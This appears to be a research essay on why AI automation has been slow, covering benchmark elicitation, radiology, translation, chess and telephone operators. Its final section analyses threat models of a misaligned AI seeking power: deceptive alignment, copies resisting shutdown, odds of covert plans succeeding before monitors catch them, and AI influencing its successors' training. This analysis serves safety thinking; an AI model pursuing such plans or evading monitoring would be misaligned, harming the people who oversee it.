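The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of past freelance projects, is closer to paid work, and its developers improved the agents' working conditions several times. In the first runs, agents worked on computers without much of the relevant software and had one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. Brand and Burnham thought these runs probably understated what the models could do. One scaffold ran on Linux, where the agents could not use Photoshop. Another steered them towards a particular video generator that tended to garble text, so their videos had the same flaw.

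The developers then installed more software and allowed much more time. With these upgrades, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent in the first runs. If the newer model was at least as capable as the earlier ones, the upgrades added no more than about 1.5 percentage points to the best score.

For the July 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one, and a critic agent to review their work. The best score rose to 15.8%, but the models had changed too, so we can't credit the whole rise to elicitation.

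One comparison within the July runs separates the effect of better models from that of better conditions fairly well. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same scaffold, software, time limit and critic as the top scorer, Claude Fable 5, but reached only 8.3%, which was 7.5 points lower. Fable 5 also had a larger spending cap, but most of the difference must come from the model. The difference equals over half of the 13.3-point rise since October 2025. The rest of the rise could come from better models, better conditions or both.

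The two causes also interact. Another 23 hours would help only an agent that can model a ring, and that agent may need ten of them to finish. Fable 5 might have scored far less under the original one-hour limit, in which case the better conditions were essential to its score, even if they did little for Opus 4.5. Running Opus 4.5 under the July conditions and Fable 5 under the original ones would show how much each change mattered.

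### Why the claim is hard to refute

A model that succeeds at a task shows that it has the ability, but no number of failures can prove that it lacks the ability, because someone can always reply that a better prompt or another tool would have worked. A company can therefore keep blaming its customers for the failures indefinitely.

The claim can be tested. If a model has a lot of latent ability, people should get much more out of it as their tools and methods improve, even if its weights stay the same. Researchers could retest the unchanged Opus 4.5 on freelance projects every year with the best scaffold available. If it still completed about 4% of them in 2029, it probably had little latent ability, whereas if it reached 30%, users in 2025 would have been missing most of what it could do.

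Such a test shouldn't use a newer model as a critic in the scaffold, because the results would then partly reflect the newer model's ability. The scaffold should also suit the old model, since companies tune their scaffolds to their latest models. If the test allowed further training, it would need a limit, perhaps 1% of the original training cost, or the researchers could end up building a new model instead of drawing out the old one's ability.

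METR's comparison is a short version of this test, and it is evidence against large gains from scaffolds in software. But it covered only months of progress in scaffolds, and METR already had good methods for the tasks.

### Change without a new model

Latent ability could be put to use quickly because the expensive training is already done. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a firm's reports to the required standard in a good scaffold, but only 10% in the chat window that staff use. If the supplier makes the good scaffold the default, the share of reports the firm automates could quadruple within weeks, even if every AI company had stopped training new models.

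The change would be slower if each worker had to learn new habits. Many of OpenAI's business customers had never switched on reasoning, even though they were paying for it. But a developer can have the software decide when to use reasoning, so workers don't have to learn to do it themselves. A company can also give one good set of instructions to every employee who does the same job.

Davidson and colleagues note that many people can add tools and scaffolds to a released model, so it may later be able to do more than it could at release. They therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous.

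This part of the gap should close within months where developers can build better prompts, scaffolds and tools into their products. It could last for years where workers must first discover what to ask for. However, experienced Claude users have only a small advantage, which suggests that better habits alone would not automate much more work.

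## What do radiology, translation and chess show?

Machines matched or beat experts at important parts of radiology, translation and chess long before anyone could hand a job to an AI agent. Each case is a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without a researcher arranging it. Demand for radiologists grew and human chess became more popular than ever, but translators lost work and income.

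### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Chicago Booth Review, he thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

The technical part of the forecast held up fairly well. A year later CheXNet, a free model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,614 medical devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%, or more than 1,200 devices. Some look for disease, while others sharpen images or measure organs.

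The part about jobs was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and some imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average that year, the third-highest pay of any medical specialty, according to the trade site AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Mousa's slightly earlier figure of $520,000 was 48% above the 2015 level. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the gain after inflation was about a tenth.

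High test scores did not reliably predict how well the tools would work in another hospital. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from outside the hospital that supplied the training images. Developers often miss this because they test at too few hospitals. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Training sets also leave out blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses, so the models learn mostly from easy cases. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

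Hospitals had a similar disappointment earlier with software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). In trials during the 1990s, doctors using the software did better than doctors alone. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying $7 extra for each mammogram read with it, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the computer's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many of those who saw prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer.

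Even an AI that read images perfectly would leave radiologists with other work. Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI made the reading instant, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times, as many patients. But one of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If reading takes up 90% of their time, the limit would be ten times as many patients, so the 2012 figure shouldn't be applied to the whole profession.

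Rules on signatures and payment also keep a doctor involved. When software only assists, a physician must still read the scan and sign the report, and the maker has to show only that the product performs as well as one already on the market. Software that works alone must also detect and reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products the FDA allows to work alone. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and refers patients with poor photographs to a specialist. Health insurers have been reluctant to pay for fully autonomous readings. Some malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, so the maker of IDx-DR promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors.

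Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. At Vancouver General Hospital, going digital made radiologists 27% more productive at ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed picture. A 60% rise in scans would exceed the productivity gain for X-rays but not for CT scans, so demand protects jobs only while it grows faster than productivity.

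In 2026, developers moved closer to software that reads whole images. In June, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the FDA had granted breakthrough designation to two devices that draft chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't allow the maker to sell the device. One of the two, Aidoc's First Read, leaves final approval of the report to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. Most earlier tools answer a single question about a single type of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows a broken rib, so a tool that reports on everything in an image could replace many of them.

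Some hospital executives want to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has claimed that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, made a narrower claim. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients.

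That figure wouldn't justify letting AI work alone, because it covers only scans that show nothing wrong. A program that called every scan negative would score 100%. A hospital needs to know how often patients turn out to be ill after the AI has cleared them. European regulators had already cleared one tool, ChestLink, to read chest X-rays without a radiologist in 2022 (*Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*).

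Radiology supports the explanations based on misleading tests, liability and remaining human work, but it can't show which matters most, because all three obstacles were present at once. An ageing population would also have increased demand for scans even without AI. If the FDA approved autonomous tools that worked well in ordinary hospitals and employment still grew, remaining human work and rising demand would look like the stronger explanations.

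### Translation

Translators have much less protection from signatures and licences. Google Translate appeared in 2006, and machine translation improved sharply around 2016, when developers switched to neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system matched professional translators on Chinese news, but the judges had compared isolated sentences. When other researchers asked professionals to judge whole articles, the professionals preferred the human versions, partly because some mistakes, such as translating a name in two ways, are visible only across several sentences.

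The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* still says computers can't match human translators in most cases, but many clients don't need them to. Some companies now skip human checking because they are satisfied with the machine's output, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026).

Machine translation began to affect translators' jobs before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation app. Places where people used Google Translate more had weaker translator employment. The researchers tried to rule out other causes by isolating differences in use that local demand for translators could not explain. They also ran placebo tests, which check whether the method finds effects where none should exist.

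Frey estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 translation jobs from emerging between 2010 and 2023. Slator, a language-industry news site, quotes official figures of 78,300 interpreter and translator jobs in 2023. On these numbers, machine translation had made the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would have been, mostly by slowing its growth.

The translation software company wxrks objects on its blog that the study measures use through Google searches, while large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts. That is a good reason to doubt the exact number of lost jobs, but it doesn't explain why translators did worse in places where people searched more.

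By 2025 the official count had fallen to 73,900, a drop of about 6% in two years. Self-employed people made up 32% of the total in 2023 and 28% in 2025, so the number of employees stayed at about 53,200 and almost all of the 4,400 lost jobs were among the self-employed. This makes sense because a client can stop ordering from a freelancer without dismissing anyone. The count also includes interpreters, whose spoken work in courts and hospitals is harder to automate, so the fall among translators alone may be steeper.

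The Financial Times reports that translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20% from its peak, and that their typical wages are now below the economy-wide average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median pay at $60,170, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Both could be right, because very high earners pull the economy's average wage well above its median.

Much of the remaining work is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. One large agency used to pay a Czech subtitle translator $5 per minute of video, but now pays $1.50 for post-editing. The translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Thorough checking can be slow because it means comparing the draft with the original line by line. A translator in Taiwan told the Financial Times that it was two or three times harder than translating from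 scratch. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people replace them.

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) found the same shift to post-editing in Canada. Of the translators who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Only 175 of about 2,750 members of the professional association finished the survey, and worried translators may have been more likely to respond. But the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has announced that it will cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

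The obstacles that slowed AI in radiology are weak in translation. Most translations need no licensed person's signature, and a clumsy subtitle rarely harms anyone. The core task is also easy to separate from the rest of the job, because an agency can have a machine translate a text and then send the draft to a freelancer to correct. The low rates for this post-editing suggest that the remaining human work doesn't always keep its value. The newspaper contrasted translators, who lost the problem-solving to AI and were left with checking, with programmers, who handed AI the typing and kept the problem-solving.

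Even so, the number of translators did not begin to fall markedly until around 2021, about 15 years after Google Translate appeared. That supports the view that new technology takes a long time to spread, even when people need only a web browser to use it.

### Chess

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer, and played the first such match in 1998. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at choosing which positions to examine more deeply and at comparing the programs' suggestions.

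In chess, human–computer teams lost their advantage over programs playing alone as the programs improved. By 2017, the programs were finishing ahead of the best teams in tournaments open to both. The teams had therefore kept their advantage for between ten and twenty years.

The advantage of adding a human partner to a chess program can disappear as the program improves. Suppose a program finds the best move in 90 out of 100 difficult positions. Its human partner overrules it eight times, correcting six errors and spoiling two good moves, so the team gets 94 right. A later program finds the best move in 99 of the positions. If the partner still overrules it eight times, at most one change can help and at least seven must hurt, so the team gets no more than 93 right. A sensible partner would stop overruling the program, but would then contribute nothing.

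Radiologists who check AI could eventually face the same problem, if the software's errors in ordinary hospitals became that rare. The mammogram trial shows the opposite danger, because doctors trusted a computer that still missed many cancers. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, so it is easy to tell when the human partner has become a burden, whereas a hospital might not notice for years.

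Human chess has remained popular even though a phone can now beat any grandmaster. The largest chess website, Chess.com, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Many of those account holders no longer play, but the growth was real. Audiences still watch grandmasters play each other, and organisers work hard to stop players from secretly consulting a computer. Chess programs have also made the games easier to follow by showing viewers who is winning.

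Chess spectators pay to see which person wins and how the players cope with pressure, so a stronger machine doesn't replace human players. In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move, and the main federation lets them use computers. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws.

Chess supports the explanation that sometimes the person is part of what the customer is buying, but this applies to few occupations. Athletes, musicians and actors can rely on it to some extent, whereas a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, and a factory needs a manual its workers can understand. Even in chess, only a small number of players earn a good living from tournaments.

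### The telephone operators

People often choose these cases because the workers survived. An article about why AI hasn't replaced some profession needs a profession that still exists, so lamplighters rarely come up. Choosing examples this way would make workers look safe even if automation had eliminated most of the occupations that machines could do.

Translators were still one of the reassuring examples in June 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) wrote that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". Two months earlier, The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) had reported a British writers' union survey which found that 36% of translators had already lost work to generative AI. By 2026 the Financial Times was using translation to show how technology can damage a skilled job.

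Automation displaced telephone operators even faster. In the early twentieth century, they connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and at one time they made up more than half the workforce at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when cities switched to dial telephones, which let customers connect their own calls. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50–80% and never recovered.

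Young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as before, but more of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers instead. Ten years later, women who were already operators were less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The employment rate can stay stable even when the people whose jobs disappear suffer serious losses.

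Inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how replacing the operators took nearly a century. AT&T began the change because manual switching became too complicated in large cities. N customers have N × (N − 1) / 2 possible connections, so ten times as many customers means about a hundred times as many connections. Someone looking at the occupation in 1910 would have seen a generation-old machine and a great many operators still at work, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the job was safe.

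The table compares the conditions in the four occupations.

| Occupation | Does someone have to approve the machine's work? | Is the core task easy to separate from the job? | Do customers want to watch or deal with a person? | What happened to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Usually | Partly | Sometimes | More demand and higher pay |
| Translators | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Fewer jobs and lower rates |
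| Chess players | No | Yes | Yes | A larger audience |
| Telephone operators | No | Yes | Rarely | Most local jobs disappeared |

Workers did badly where all three protections were weak. But four occupations are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to find conditions that fit an outcome when the outcome is already known. A fairer test would choose occupations by how much of their work AI can do, before their outcomes are known, and then follow all of them. The payroll studies that compare workers by exposure to AI come closer to this, although they cover only a few years.

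### Does general-purpose AI break the pattern?

Mechanical switching could only connect calls, so it did not threaten the typing and secretarial jobs that the next generation of young women took. A general-purpose model can translate a contract, type a letter and answer a customer's question. If it takes over the new jobs at the same time as the old ones, workers will have fewer other jobs to move into. Feigenbaum and Gross found that even in the operators' time, the losses outweighed the new jobs in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

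General ability also weakens some of the barriers to automation within an occupation. A model that can read a whole scan, compare it with the patient's history and discuss the result with another doctor could do much of the work that narrow tools leave to radiologists. A model that translates well may also be able to check translations, which would threaten the post-editing jobs. But better models don't change spectators' preference for human chess players or laws that require a doctor's signature.

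Past mistakes about automation are weak evidence on this question. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Chicago Booth Review includes this among the warnings that did not come true. But Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, so his failed forecast is not evidence of what would happen to employment if such machines existed.

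General-purpose AI could also spread faster than dial telephones did, because it doesn't require rebuilding telephone exchanges. Online marketplaces advertised almost 50% fewer new translation projects within two years of ChatGPT's launch, according to the Financial Times. The gap may therefore close within a few years of AI becoming good enough at work that needs no signature and that customers can easily order separately. It could last much longer in radiology, because hospitals also need regulators and insurers to accept readings that no doctor has checked.

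## Which of these obstacles would also slow a misaligned AI seeking power?

Some people find slow automation reassuring. They reason that if AI can't yet run an accounts department without help, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) could not soon gain dangerous power. Others say this doesn't follow, because the obstacles that keep AI out of an accounts department might not stop an AI seeking power. *ai is not normal technology* argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

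Whether an AI would ever seek power is a separate question. But if one might, it matters which of these obstacles would slow it, because the others would offer no protection.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, but they don't base their case for safety on slow adoption alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. Their economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to adoption. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first making sure it has the right goals.

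### Ability, permission and the physical world

An AI that lacks the ability to do something will fail even if everyone wants it to succeed. Lack of permission stops an AI only where someone else has to agree. Physical limits, such as the time needed to build a power station, apply to everyone.

| Obstacle to automation | Kind of limit | Would it slow a misaligned AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
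| Weakness at work that is hard to check | Ability | Yes | A plan to gain power has no answer key, and agents judge their own work poorly |
| Errors on long tasks | Ability | Yes | A long plan offers as many chances to go wrong as a long project |
| Missing context | Ability | Yes, except where it already works | It would know little about organisations it had never worked in |
| Run cost | Ability | Yes | Somebody has to pay for the computing it uses |
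| Users' poor prompts and tools | Ability | Partly | It wouldn't depend on a user's instructions, but it would still need good tools |
| Old software and procedures | Ability and permission | Partly | It would meet the same old systems, but it wouldn't have to reorganise a firm |
| Liability, insurance and regulation | Permission | Only where it needs consent | A lawsuit wouldn't deter it, but it might deter the people it has to deal with |
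| Customers' trust | Permission | Only where it needs cooperation | It has no product to sell, but it may need people's help |
| Remaining human work | All three | Less than it slows the economy | It could leave much of that work undone |
| Factories, electricity and experiments | Physical world | Yes | Building and testing things takes time, whoever does it |

AI's abilities were still substantially limited in late 2026. An agent that overlooks the main finding of a small experiment, as some did in Epoch AI's tests, would probably also make mistakes in a plan to gain power. But AI's abilities were improving quickly, as the rising scores on freelance projects show, so its incompetence may not remain a safeguard.

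Limits on what AI is permitted to do would slow a misaligned AI less directly. It would not be deterred by professional codes or insurance exclusions, but it would still need computers, money and some human cooperation. The people who control access to these care about liability. JPMorgan Chase's ban on outside agents applies to every such agent the bank detects, whatever its goals, so a rule that delays useful automation can also make it harder for a misaligned AI to obtain money.

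A medical trial faces both permission and physical limits. It needs patients' consent, which an unscrupulous actor might ignore. It also takes months to show whether a drug works, and no amount of intelligence removes that wait. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect that much valuable new knowledge will require experiments on people or organisations, and that societies will limit how much AI can speed these up.

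### Why capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to modify its environment. A model might be able to run a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it to the controls. People can therefore try to prevent a loss of control either by stopping a capable system from gaining much power or by making sure that a powerful system has acceptable goals.

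People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, mostly doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they concentrate on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit an AI system's power. They would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Engineers already use such methods for dangerous machines and ordinary software.

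They also think organisations will test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. On this view, slow adoption protects people because AI is tested at every stage.

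Such tests would catch a clumsy system, but they are weaker against one that behaves well only while it lacks power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Testers also have the advantage that they can examine a system's internal workings. *ai is not normal technology* replies that the problem may be unsolvable, and that institutions have not waited for a solution. The American armed forces, for instance, already use AI widely.

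Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their theory does not cover that example. This exclusion matters because an army at war may accept risks that a hospital would not, and its systems control weapons.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the question. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* considers nuclear war a better comparison, because the danger depends on billions of future choices about how to use AI, which nobody can measure in advance. Each comparison is partly right, since researchers can measure whether today's models deceive people but not how much access governments will give to future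 models.

Removing bottlenecks can also give an AI more power without making it more capable. A person who approves payments or reviews code slows the work down, but also limits what an AI can do unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be constantly tempted to remove such checks to work more efficiently. They think the risks will discourage firms from going too far, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. But the software company that let more of its code through without human review saw no rise in reversed changes, so it had little commercial reason to restore the earlier level of review.

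### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers, even if they weren't much cleverer than people. He leaves aside why they might turn against people and asks only whether they could win if they did.

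His calculation assumes that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He puts training the first AI able to do everything a remote worker can do at 10³⁰ basic computing operations, and running one copy at 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Copies that earned money could pay for more computing to run more copies.

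Karnofsky accepts that AI systems would be vulnerable because they run on servers that people can switch off. The systems would need property, money and human allies before they could resist being switched off. But he doubts that people should count on being able to shut them down, because a large group of capable systems working together would probably find some way to protect itself.

The calculation assumes that the model can do everything a remote worker does, which was not yet true in late 2026. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a model would be a huge workforce. But if a model misreads a client's brief, its copies would mostly misread it in the same way, since repeated runs of an agent tend to fail on the same tasks. More copies help with work that people can divide up and check, but they don't supply an ability that every copy lacks.

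Karnofsky also argues that slow adoption might not help once such a system exists. If people used only a small part of the world's computers for human-level AI, the rest would still be available to buy or rent. A single system that escaped control might then face little competition from other AI, so low use should not be treated as proof of safety. However, slow adoption also gives fewer AI systems access to companies' money and machinery, and a system seeking to rent computers would still need the money to do so.

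### Choosing the tasks, but needing every step

An economy needs nearly all its tasks done, so a few slow ones can hold back total output. An AI seeking power might need only some of them. If AI could do 300 of an economy's 1,000 kinds of task, the other 700 would still limit growth, but they would not slow a plan that needed only the 300. An AI could therefore become dangerous while GDP was growing at an ordinary rate.

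The computer security literature contains versions of this argument and its main rival. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose the target, time and goal, and need only one success, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running reliably. But attackers have to get through all the defences, attacks take time, and defenders design their own networks and can watch them. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

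It may seem contradictory that an attacker needs only one success but must also get through every defence. Both can be true, because an attacker may have several routes to choose from but must complete every step of the one it takes. The same goes for any covert plan. Let q be the chance that an AI can do a given step, n the number of steps in a route and m the number of routes. As in the earlier model of long tasks, one route works with probability qⁿ. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

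1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ.

If each step has a 90% chance of success, a 20-step route works 12% of the time. With ten independent routes of that length, the chance that at least one works is 73%. If each route has 50 steps, that chance is only 5%, so having several routes raises the chance of success much more when plans are short. Real routes overlap, however. If all ten require a large amount of computing and the AI can't get it, none of them works, so people can protect themselves best by guarding whatever every route requires.

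Secrecy makes trial and error harder as well. Much of what agents achieved in 2026 came from repeated attempts with frequent feedback, and a failed attempt at a benchmark task does no harm. An AI acting against its operators would risk discovery with each failure. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability s, leads to discovery with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed, so that the AI can try again. The chance that it succeeds before people discover it is

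s / (s + d).

If a misaligned AI keeps trying to gain power until it succeeds or is caught, with a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught on each attempt, it succeeds one time in six. If the chance of being caught is only 0.5%, it succeeds two times in three. The AI is equally skilled in both cases, so good monitoring protects people even if they can't make the AI less capable.

This model assumes that discovery ends the plan, which may be too optimistic. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble, but doesn't expect the whole world to give up AI because of them. Events in 2026 fit that expectation. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. People kept using AI and companies kept releasing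 more capable models, though these incidents don't show that any of the models was seeking power.

### What cyberattacks show about ignoring permission

Criminals are the closest existing example of actors who use AI without waiting for permission. Software makers were already releasing security fixes at record rates in September 2026, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. They still had not seen one in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*).

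A criminal group doesn't need approval from lawyers or insurers to try a new tool. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, Dave Chismon cites a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. A company that wants AI to defend its network has to decide how far to let it act alone on systems the business depends on. Chismon therefore expected AI-assisted attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace.

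The rest of the November report is less alarming. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but exploited no new kind of weakness. The tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So attackers who didn't need anyone's permission to use AI were still limited by what it could do.

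These attacks are only limited evidence of what a misaligned AI would do alone, because people chose the targets, paid for the computing and collected the proceeds. Criminals can also succeed by attacking only careless victims, but an AI seeking lasting power would have to overcome careful ones too. And defenders can move quickly when the people who find a fault also have the authority to fix it. The Linux project, which maintains a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and the head of the NCSC says AI has made such repairs faster than ever.

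### Inside the AI companies

AI companies face the fewest obstacles when they use their own models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and Anthropic needs no customer's approval to give it another internal task. The company already has the computers, its staff know the tools well, and it can reorganise its own procedures. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is therefore weak evidence of how much access AI has at the companies that develop it.

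That access matters because these companies also train the next models. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says people should worry most about opportunities for AI to interfere with the training of other AI. A misaligned model in a law firm could harm that firm's clients, but one that influenced its successors could affect every customer of the company that made it.

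Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model would still need chips, electricity and access to other organisations. Inside an AI company, however, the chips and electricity are already there, and the company decides how much access the AI gets. Protection there depends mainly on the company's supervision, which competition may encourage it to relax.

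### Gaining power through adoption

In the same interview, Karnofsky describes a misaligned AI that does nothing hostile for a long time. People come to trust it, give it more of their work and make it more powerful themselves. This AI would gain power through ordinary adoption, so everything that slows automation would slow it too. Karnofsky points out that it might also fail to coordinate with AI systems at other companies, or be replaced by a newer model with different goals. Slow adoption makes replacement more likely, because AI companies can release several new models in the time a large firm takes to reorganise its work.

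People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems society depends on. This could follow from existing trends and incentives.

A government that gets much of its revenue from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. Workers can also strike if it treats them badly. If AI did most of the work, the government could collect its taxes from a few companies that own AI systems, and a strike would not threaten anyone. The public would lose much of its influence even if each employer had a good reason to automate and voters approved of every step.

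All the obstacles in the table would delay this process, because it consists of people and organisations handing over their work to AI. Limits on what AI is permitted to do protect people for as long as they choose to keep them. But an insurer that learns to price AI's errors, or a regulator that lets AI read scans without a doctor checking them, removes part of that protection for reasons unrelated to power.

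Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and the concentration of power. They think these problems matter more than catastrophic misalignment if AI develops like earlier technologies, but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI had stopped improving in late 2026, people would have kept most of their work and the bargaining power that comes with it. If it keeps improving, slow adoption still leaves time for the measures that Kulveit and colleagues think necessary, including international coordination and comprehensive regulation. But governments would have to act while the economy still depended on their citizens' work.
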